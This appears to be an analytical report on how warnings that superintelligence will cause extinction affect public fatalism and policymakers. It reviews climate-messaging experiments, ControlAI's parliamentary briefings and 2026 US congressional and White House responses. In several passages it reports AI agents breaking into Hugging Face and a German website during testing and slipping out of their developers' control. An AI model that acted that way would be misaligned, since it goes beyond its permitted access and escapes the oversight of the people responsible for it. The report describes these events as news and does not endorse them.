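The numbers are standardised regression coefficients, so −0.25 means that people one standard deviation higher on that attitude scored a quarter of a standard deviation lower on policy support, with the other three attitudes held constant. People who had more doubt about whether humanity will act showed slightly more policy support and willingness to act, while those who had more doubt about whether it can act showed less of both. The link between constructive hope and willingness to act was stronger among people with more constructive doubt. The most willing people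 therefore tended to think that humanity could solve the problem but was not doing enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to put their readers in a similar state of mind. But the surveys may exaggerate how much fatalism discourages people, because some people who agreed with the fatalistic statements were not worried at all. Agreement with those statements was strongly correlated (0.64) with false hope, which includes the view that there is no need to worry because nature will take care of the problem. Some of these people probably doubted that humans affect the climate much. The researchers also surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether fatalism made people passive or passive people used fatalism as an excuse.

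### Gloomy messages in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries either to receive one of 11 interventions or to read a passage from a literary text, with roughly 5,000 people in each group. One intervention presented the consequences of climate change in what the researchers called a "doom and gloom" style.

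Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about cutting emissions. Finally, they could do some tedious work for charity, searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight.

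| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message | Most effective intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | None on average | Making the danger seem closer (+2.3) |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | None on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future (+2.6) |
| Willingness to share information | 12.1 percent more sharing | The gloomy message |
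| Pages completed to plant trees (0 to 8) | Fewer | None did better than the control text |

In Scientific American, members of the team applied these results to a dispute among climate writers. The journalist David Wallace-Wells is known for stressing how bad climate change could get, while the climate scientist Michael Mann and the data scientist Hannah Ritchie argue that this demoralises people. The team concluded that both sides were right, because gloomy messages made people share more but could also discourage them from acting.

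The second half of this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. People planted fewer trees after the gloomy message, but they also planted fewer after writing to a child in the future, which raised support for climate policies more than any other intervention. The interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest to complete. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that participants had limited time for the survey and had less of it left for the trees. If so, the drop in planting doesn't show that the gloomy message convinced people climate change is unstoppable.

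The fall in policy support looks more like backlash than fatalism. It occurred among people whose belief in climate change before the message was estimated at 0 to 65 out of 100. Fatalists accept that the danger is real, so a message that made people fatalistic should have reduced support among strong believers. A sceptic who becomes less willing to pay a carbon tax after a dire warning is reacting against the message.

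The gloomy message's clearest effect was to increase sharing, which matches Drew Spartz's experience with the title of his AI video. Campaigners could use gloom to spread a message, but they would need something else to get people to work for it. Vlasceanu and colleagues also tested a message about successful collective action, which raised policy support among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately. An AI campaign could try a similar message about earlier arms treaties.

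### Letters from 2050

If gloomy messages make people fatalistic, people should think a good outcome is less likely after reading them. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of this from an experiment with American parents. All participants read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. A control group read a neutral report, while the others read letters written by an AI system in the voice of either an unnamed person in the future or their own child, using the child's real name, age and location.

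The letters raised parents' empathy with people living in 2050 by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies, and the margins of error rule out a change of more than about a quarter of a point in either direction. Parents could also keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a charity that plants trees. Those who read the letters were three or four percentage points more likely to give it away, a difference that chance could explain.

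Parents who read the letters rated the good future as less likely than the control group did, by 0.42 points out of seven for letters from a stranger and 0.30 for letters from their child. They did not rate the bad future as clearly more likely. Perhaps the vivid account of the good future sounded too good to be true, or the vivid account of the bad one made a good outcome harder to imagine. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every letter described both futures.

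Powdthavee and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and they ask readers to interpret it cautiously. They counted only parents who had read about both futures, which left 659 people in the control group but 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups began at similar sizes, more parents stopped reading the letters than the report. Those who kept reading may have differed from those who stopped.

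The loss of optimism may have been real, but support for climate policies stayed the same. Parents who thought the bad future likely were also somewhat more supportive of the policies than other parents, whereas fatalism would have made them less supportive. A few minutes with a letter may be too little to make anyone give up, but most people would spend about as long on an article about AI.

Other experiments on descriptions of the future found no effect in either direction. In *The Limits of Alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) found in two Spanish surveys that information about possible future climates did not significantly change people's support for publicly funded climate measures or how much they were willing to pay. Stefanie Stantcheva, a co-author of Dechezleprêtre's, reports that among 40,000 people in 20 countries, videos about the effects of climate change did not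 increase support for climate policies, but videos explaining how the policies work did. Telling people about the danger again may achieve little when most of them already accept it. Explaining how a halt to AI development would work may be more useful, as the research on response efficacy also suggests.

### A trial of climate doom

Few researchers have studied people who already think that civilisation is doomed. The economists David Bilén, Mattias Sundemo and Åsa Löfgren, who are working with the political scientist Sverker Jagers, registered a trial on the subject in October 2025. They had been discussing whether people who see collapse as inevitable might support extreme policies or instead lose interest in policy because they think it is too late.

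They define "doomers" by comparing people's beliefs with the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate panel. In the panel's middle-of-the-road scenario, the effects of climate change get worse by 2100, but the world has more people and a higher average income than today. A doomer expects the effects to get worse and thinks the projections imply a large fall in population, income per person or both. By this definition, a doomer is mistaken about what scientists project but doesn't necessarily think disaster is unavoidable.

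*Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) describes a plan to recruit 10,000 Americans through YouGov. One group of 2,000 would be told the projected effects of climate change, and another of 3,000 would also be told the projections of economic and population growth. Each would have a control group of the same size. The researchers would then measure support for moderate policies, such as labelling and modest carbon taxes, and for more extreme ones, such as bans on fossil fuels. They would also ask about emotions and about protests, including civil disobedience, and let participants choose between keeping a real bonus and spending it on reducing carbon emissions.

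The researchers predicted that both kinds of information would increase support for moderate policies by about the same amount, but that adding the reassuring projections of growth would reduce support for extreme ones. If they are right, belief in doom makes people more willing to take drastic action and has little effect on their support for moderate action. That would suit MIRI, and it would not hurt campaigners who want licensing or safety tests.

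Bilén and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in November and December 2025. In February 2026, they presented very preliminary findings from about 6,000 of the respondents, comparing doomers with the rest. They do not appear to have published the results of the experiment yet. The experiment is large enough to detect differences of about four percentage points, so a null result would also be informative.

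### Fear and dread

Some psychologists think the kind of fear matters. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 British adults how strongly they felt ten emotions at that moment. People who were more fearful supported climate policies more, while people who felt more dread supported them less. None of the emotions predicted belief in climate change, and the ten together did not predict how many trees people planted. Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions* describes dread as an overwhelming fear with a sense that the outcome is inevitable, which could leave people feeling powerless.

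If this is correct, a warning of almost certain extinction could turn useful fear into harmful dread. However, participants saw only the word "dread" beside a slider and may not have taken it to mean inevitability. Helplessness, which is closer to fatalism, had no significant link with policy support. The researchers also asked about feelings in general, so some of the dread participants reported may have had nothing to do with AI.

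The statistics are also fragile. Gradidge and colleagues estimated 30 links between ten emotions and three outcomes, and chance alone would typically make one or two look significant. Fear and dread are so alike that it may be hard to separate their effects in a regression, which can give them opposite signs even when neither has much influence. The 418 participants came from the British part of the 63-country experiment, so most had just seen one of its interventions, and there were too few people to analyse the interventions separately.

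Distressed people do not necessarily give up. Gradidge and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were more distressed about climate change also campaigned more about it. Other work they cite suggests that feelings of withdrawal, such as helplessness and isolation, may be linked to less action. To find out whether a message is harmful, campaigners should therefore ask people whether they feel able to act, as well as whether they are upset.

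### People who expect the world to end

Many people believed the world was ending long before anyone worried about AI. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues at the University of British Columbia surveyed about 3,500 people, including Christians, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion, to learn how beliefs about the end of the world relate to attitudes to global dangers. Other researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Billet's team thought it a mistake to assume that people who expect the end soon will give up on the future, because some doomsday movements have started revolutions while others have waited passively.

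UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a study that asked people how soon they expected the end, whether humans would cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force would, how much influence they personally had over it, and how they felt about it. About one American in three saw the end as personal and imminent. Billet told DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime see dangers such as climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe, fear them more, and want to take costly action to stop them.

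The researchers also asked about extreme action against global dangers, such as devoting 10 percent of the United States' GDP to the effort, IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* reports. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, people who thought the end was near and humans were causing it saw more risk and supported more extreme action, while people who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support measures to prevent it.

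Like the 2013 climate surveys, this research suggests that people's willingness to act depends less on how bad they expect things to be than on whether they think humans are in control. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a near, human-caused end that governments could still prevent, which should put their readers among those who favour drastic measures. But a reader might come to see the race between AI companies as something no ordinary person can affect, and so have more in common with the people who thought the end was in God's hands.

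Billet's findings are correlations, and people who worry about everything may be more likely both to expect the end of the world and to support emergency spending. People who have believed for years that an apocalypse is coming also differ from people who have just read about AI for the first time. Telling a researcher that the government should spend a tenth of national income on a problem takes no effort, so the results are better evidence of support for drastic policies than of willingness to campaign for them.

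### Signs of fatalism about AI

Some evidence about AI bears on fatalism, but only indirectly. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, most respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI, and most also expected developers to build superhuman AI anyway. Some respondents must therefore have wanted a pause they didn't expect to get. But people can expect superhuman AI without thinking it is unstoppable, since someone who puts the chance at 70 percent also expects it.

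Experiments have not shown that warnings about AI make people give up immediately. In the Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 test, Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown made readers more worried and more likely to say they would vote in a referendum on a temporary halt. People who thought a halt was impossible would have had little reason to vote on one. Roniger's fearful article also slightly increased readers' plans to learn or talk about the risks.

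The result that looks most like fatalism comes from Social Change Lab's trial, in which British adults who read about extinction were much less willing to act than those who read about environmental harms or job losses. Some may have decided that they could do nothing about extinction, but others may have found it too remote to care about, or not believed it. A low score for willingness to act doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and each would need a different response from campaigners. Explaining how a treaty could work may help people who feel powerless, but it would not help those who think the idea of extinction is absurd.

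Roniger asked readers about their emotions right after they finished an article, when fear is likely to be strongest, but not in the weeks that followed. Someone who feels afraid for ten minutes and then signs a petition loses far less than someone who sleeps badly for a month, or drops out of university because there seems no point in finishing. To find out how often such lasting harm happens, researchers would have to contact the same readers again weeks later.

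Researchers could test for fatalism directly and fairly simply. They could randomly assign people to read the full narrative, a milder warning or an unrelated text, then ask how likely extinction is if companies go on developing AI and how likely it is if governments agree to stop them. People who understood the narrative would rate extinction as likely in the first case and much less likely in the second, while fatalists would rate it as likely in both. A third question, on how likely governments are to agree, would identify readers who accept that a halt would work but think it will never happen.

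The researchers could also vary what the warning contains. *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism* (Feldman and Hart, 2015) compared a message about the harms of climate change with messages about whether political action can work. In an AI version, half the copies of the warning could include an extra page on how a treaty might be enforced. If that page lowered only readers' answers to the second question, it would have made them less fatalistic without making them less afraid.

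## Policymakers

Only ministers, legislators and their advisers can pass a ban or negotiate a treaty, so the campaign against superintelligence will eventually have to persuade them, whatever it achieves with the public. Doubting that governments would ever agree to a halt means guessing what these few thousand people will do.

### Two routes to a decision

Campaigners can try to persuade officials or voters. An official who becomes convinced can act before voters ask for anything, but she will have few allies and little protection if her position proves unpopular. If campaigners convince voters, officials don't have to believe that AI could kill everyone, only that doing nothing will lose them votes. But voters rarely demand a particular law, so officials choose the response, and few would choose a worldwide halt if a milder measure satisfied the voters.

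García Martínez briefs British politicians on extinction risk as a policy adviser at ControlAI. She takes opinion polls and press articles to her meetings because politicians engage more readily with subjects their constituents care about (*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 2025).

Officials also have reason to judge the claim differently from an ordinary reader, because they want to know what they can do with it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian interrupting a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A politician can press a bus operator to improve a poor service, but no single legislator can stop superintelligence. García Martínez now mentions earlier in the conversation what a legislator could do next. Witte's point about efficacy applies here too, though officials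 have more options than the public, such as asking a minister a question or proposing an amendment.

Officials also want to know who else believes the claim. García Martínez found that if she simply said AI poses an extinction risk, she had to prove it herself, which she thought a campaigner lacked the authority to do. She therefore shows politicians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and watches them read the signatories' names. Some object that company heads are exaggerating to attract investment. She answers that academic scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees have given up valuable shares to speak out.

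Finally, officials have to consider what a rival country would do, so an official could fully accept the extinction-by-default narrative and still vote against a national ban. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

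### Surveys of officials

The best survey of officials is about AI in general, and its data are more than three years old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves.

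| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Think the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

With about 500 people in each wave, changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Extinction warnings might have contributed, since the open letter asking for a six-month pause came out in March 2023 and the Center for AI Safety's statement at the end of May. But ChatGPT is the more obvious cause, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. The officials' worries were also mostly about society, with 83 percent expecting more surveillance and 69 percent more misinformation.

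Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most risks and benefits but disagreed about policy. Convincing officials of a danger may therefore win less support for a remedy than campaigners hope, because party loyalty affects officials' views on policy more than their views on risk. Still, Republican support for regulation rose by 25 points in a year, so party loyalty did not prevent their views from changing.

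Fifty-two percent of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to have to make any soon. Such officials have good reason to rely on the judgement of experts and colleagues, which fits García Martínez's experience with the list of signatories.

No one appears to have published a similar survey of national legislators' views on extinction, or an experiment that gave the warning to some legislators and a different text to others. The evidence about them comes from campaigners, journalists and the legislators' own bills and speeches.

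### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI asks the politicians it briefs to sign its short *Campaign Statement*, which notes that leading scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A signatory therefore doesn't have to think that extinction is likely, and isn't asking for a halt.

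García Martínez briefed more than 70 politicians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and one in three agreed to sign. By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 126 of them to politicians in person, and more than 100 politicians had signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which favours giving ControlAI more money, counts 125 signatories after sixteen months' work by about three full-time advisers. The two Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have roughly 1,750 members, so about 7 percent had signed.

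ControlAI publishes supporters' names, so outsiders can check the signatures, but it is much harder to check why people signed. García Martínez has an interest in presenting the briefings as a success, though she writes that politicians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she pays attention to what they do afterwards. But politicians who accept a 45-minute meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who don't, and refusing someone in person is harder than ignoring an email.

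Her most useful evidence is that more than 100 politicians signed a statement containing the word "extinction", after staff and several MPs had told her early on that nobody would. The word clearly doesn't put off every politician, but a version without it might have attracted more of them, or fewer.

To test which opening persuades more politicians to sign, ControlAI could randomly choose whether each briefing begins with extinction or another risk, such as cyberattacks. If it gave 140 briefings this way and about a third of the politicians signed, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 16 percentage points, so the test could detect only a large difference. This would still be better than the present evidence, which has no comparison group.

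According to García Martínez, the first ten signatures were the hardest to get. The next 30 or 40 came at a steady pace, and after that supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. This is what one would expect if politicians care about who else has signed, but she also cites the political problem of sexualised deepfakes, visible improvements in AI, and more constituents writing to their MPs through ControlAI's website. The group's sympathetic assessors credit such emails with only five to ten signatures.

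PauseAI made a narrower request and relied more on voters to press it. Its British members asked their MPs to sign an open letter to Google DeepMind, and 60 parliamentarians did so, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. The signatories complained that Google had released a model without details of its safety testing, which many people could object to without fearing extinction.

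Some politicians were unmoved. One said that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Others were more fatalistic, and asked how governments could manage something as powerful as advanced AI when they could not remove videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez replies that this is a reason to act before companies release the technology.

Once politicians have signed, ControlAI tries to persuade them to support a prohibition on superintelligence. García Martínez reports that MPs called for one in debates and articles in December 2025, and that the House of Lords debated an international moratorium the following month. A cross-party group proposed an amendment to a government bill in March 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent'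 AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. ControlAI has influenced what some parliamentarians say in public, but the rules for AI companies have not yet changed.

ControlAI also says its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Malo Bourgon of MIRI testified. Legislators could question someone who holds the full narrative, instead of hearing a milder version from an intermediary.

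### Congress before and after the insiders' warnings

American legislators were worrying about extinction before the summer's break-ins. At a House roundtable in April 2026, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Many attendees were uneasy about Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Other members raised different concerns, including fake pornography, energy use and government data.

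Alarming events alone did not make Congress act. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found politicians occupied with other things on 4 September. Four days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees agreed publicly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action.

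This order of events suggests that the insiders' warnings had an effect beyond that of the break-ins. But the Senate was in recess until 14 September, so some members might have spoken up that month anyway. News of another OpenAI break-in, at a German website, had also come out on 4 September. It probably also mattered that Coxon had given up his shares in Anthropic. And he said that AI could kill everyone, not that it almost certainly would.

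The reactions did not follow party lines exactly. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, while Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, warned that "we need AI to flourish". A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same Democrat supported a special committee on AI because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject.

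Party affected who came to listen. On 16 September, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and other experts briefed members of Congress behind closed doors at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that only one Republican senator attended. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl". Because the people giving the warnings used the break-in as evidence, it is hard to separate the warnings from the events.

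Senators from both parties were meanwhile discussing a law to address a different danger. Semafor, an American news site, reported that the Republican Ted Cruz said he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes one option, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The discussions shift the concern from AI itself killing everyone to people using AI to make weapons, which government agencies already know how to regulate.

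Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety. Company lobbying therefore doesn't explain every delay. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the November elections.

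### Extinction in the bills

Sponsors have to explain why a law is needed, and their explanations offer some evidence of whether the narrative influenced them.

| Proposal in 2026 | Main sponsors | What it would do | Main reasons given | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (March) | Sanders | Stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and the environment | Lost jobs, surveillance, energy use and the risk of extinction | Not passed |
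| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems | AI systems escaping control | In committee in late November |
| Senate talks on catastrophic risk (September) | Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune | Require companies to test for and report catastrophic dangers | Biological and nuclear threats | No text published by mid-September; stalled by the end of the month |
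| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Sanders, Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Break-ins, and companies losing control of their systems | In committee; Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027 |

Sanders supports his March bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders's Senate office, 2026), with a long list of quotations, mostly from technology executives. One is Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe people out. Extinction is only part of the argument, since the conditions for ending the moratorium include cheap electricity and union jobs.

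Sponsors introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). They had probably been working on it already, but the break-in gave them a reason to introduce it then. The bill fits the event poorly, because companies would have to report only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems they offer to others. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model.

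The September bill is the closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The bill is stricter in one respect, because its ban on superintelligence is permanent, while MIRI would lift its halt once people knew how to build such systems safely.

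The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, but the sponsors did not argue that this outcome was nearly certain. They relied mostly on the summer's break-ins, quoting messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, and on the companies' unkept promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous (Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders did cite warnings of extinction in a Senate speech on 2 December. He also conceded that his critics might be right, and said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*). A politician can therefore demand a ban while believing that extinction is far from certain.

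Sanders also had reasons unrelated to extinction for confronting AI companies. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, from his Senate office, he objects to deepfakes, rising electricity bills and the use of scarce water as well as to existential risk. The warnings may have led him to add a ban on superintelligence to a campaign he would have fought anyway.

The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement but would not make the American pause conditional on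 one.

### The White House and the United Nations

In May 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which a race with China leads to human extinction. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His answer suggests that a reader can come away from the scenario worrying about who would win the race. Two months later, the administration published its AI strategy under the title *Winning the Race*.

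President Trump responded to the warnings of September 2026 in the same way. He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. At the UN General Assembly the following week, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, Roll Call reported. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that superintelligence would be decisive but think nobody would win. Telling Trump that superintelligence will be enormously powerful could therefore strengthen his wish to reach it first.

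On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes technology executives urging the UN to act. The executives had more authority than any campaign group, but the United States can veto the Council's binding resolutions, and its president had rejected international control the day before. Their request also differed from what MIRI wants. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, OpenAI has proposed raising limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve.

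The main result in Washington was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it, and they did not agree to stop or slow development.

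The accord probably resulted more from the break-ins and the executives' own warnings than from the extinction-by-default narrative. Controls and audits are a natural response to a company losing track of its agents, but Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect them to prevent extinction. The administration had also introduced a voluntary security review for new models in early August, before Coxon spoke out. Voluntary rules suited both sides because the companies avoided new legal duties and Trump could respond without slowing the race with China.

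The signing of the accord cannot have caused the Senate talks to stall, because Everett and Gold had published their account of the stalled talks that morning, before the White House event. At most, senators knew that an accord was coming and saw less need to hurry. Johnson attended the event and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

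### After the midterm elections

The November elections were the first large test of influence through voters. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

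The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many people were voting about extinction and how many about their electricity bills. The ballot measures suggest that local costs mattered a lot. But the two concerns can support each other. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause on AI development.

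Party leaders have so far promised something milder than a pause. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that a spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, described plans for laws on national security, workers and consumers that would keep America "at the forefront of innovation". Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat who helped introduce the superintelligence ban, wants a pause on advanced AI first. Incoming committee heads have resisted even the proposal for a special AI committee, mostly to protect their own powers rather than because of their views on the danger.

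Supporters of a ban will also need Republican votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the two parties could find common ground on "catastrophic risk", a phrase he had used in September for biological and nuclear threats.
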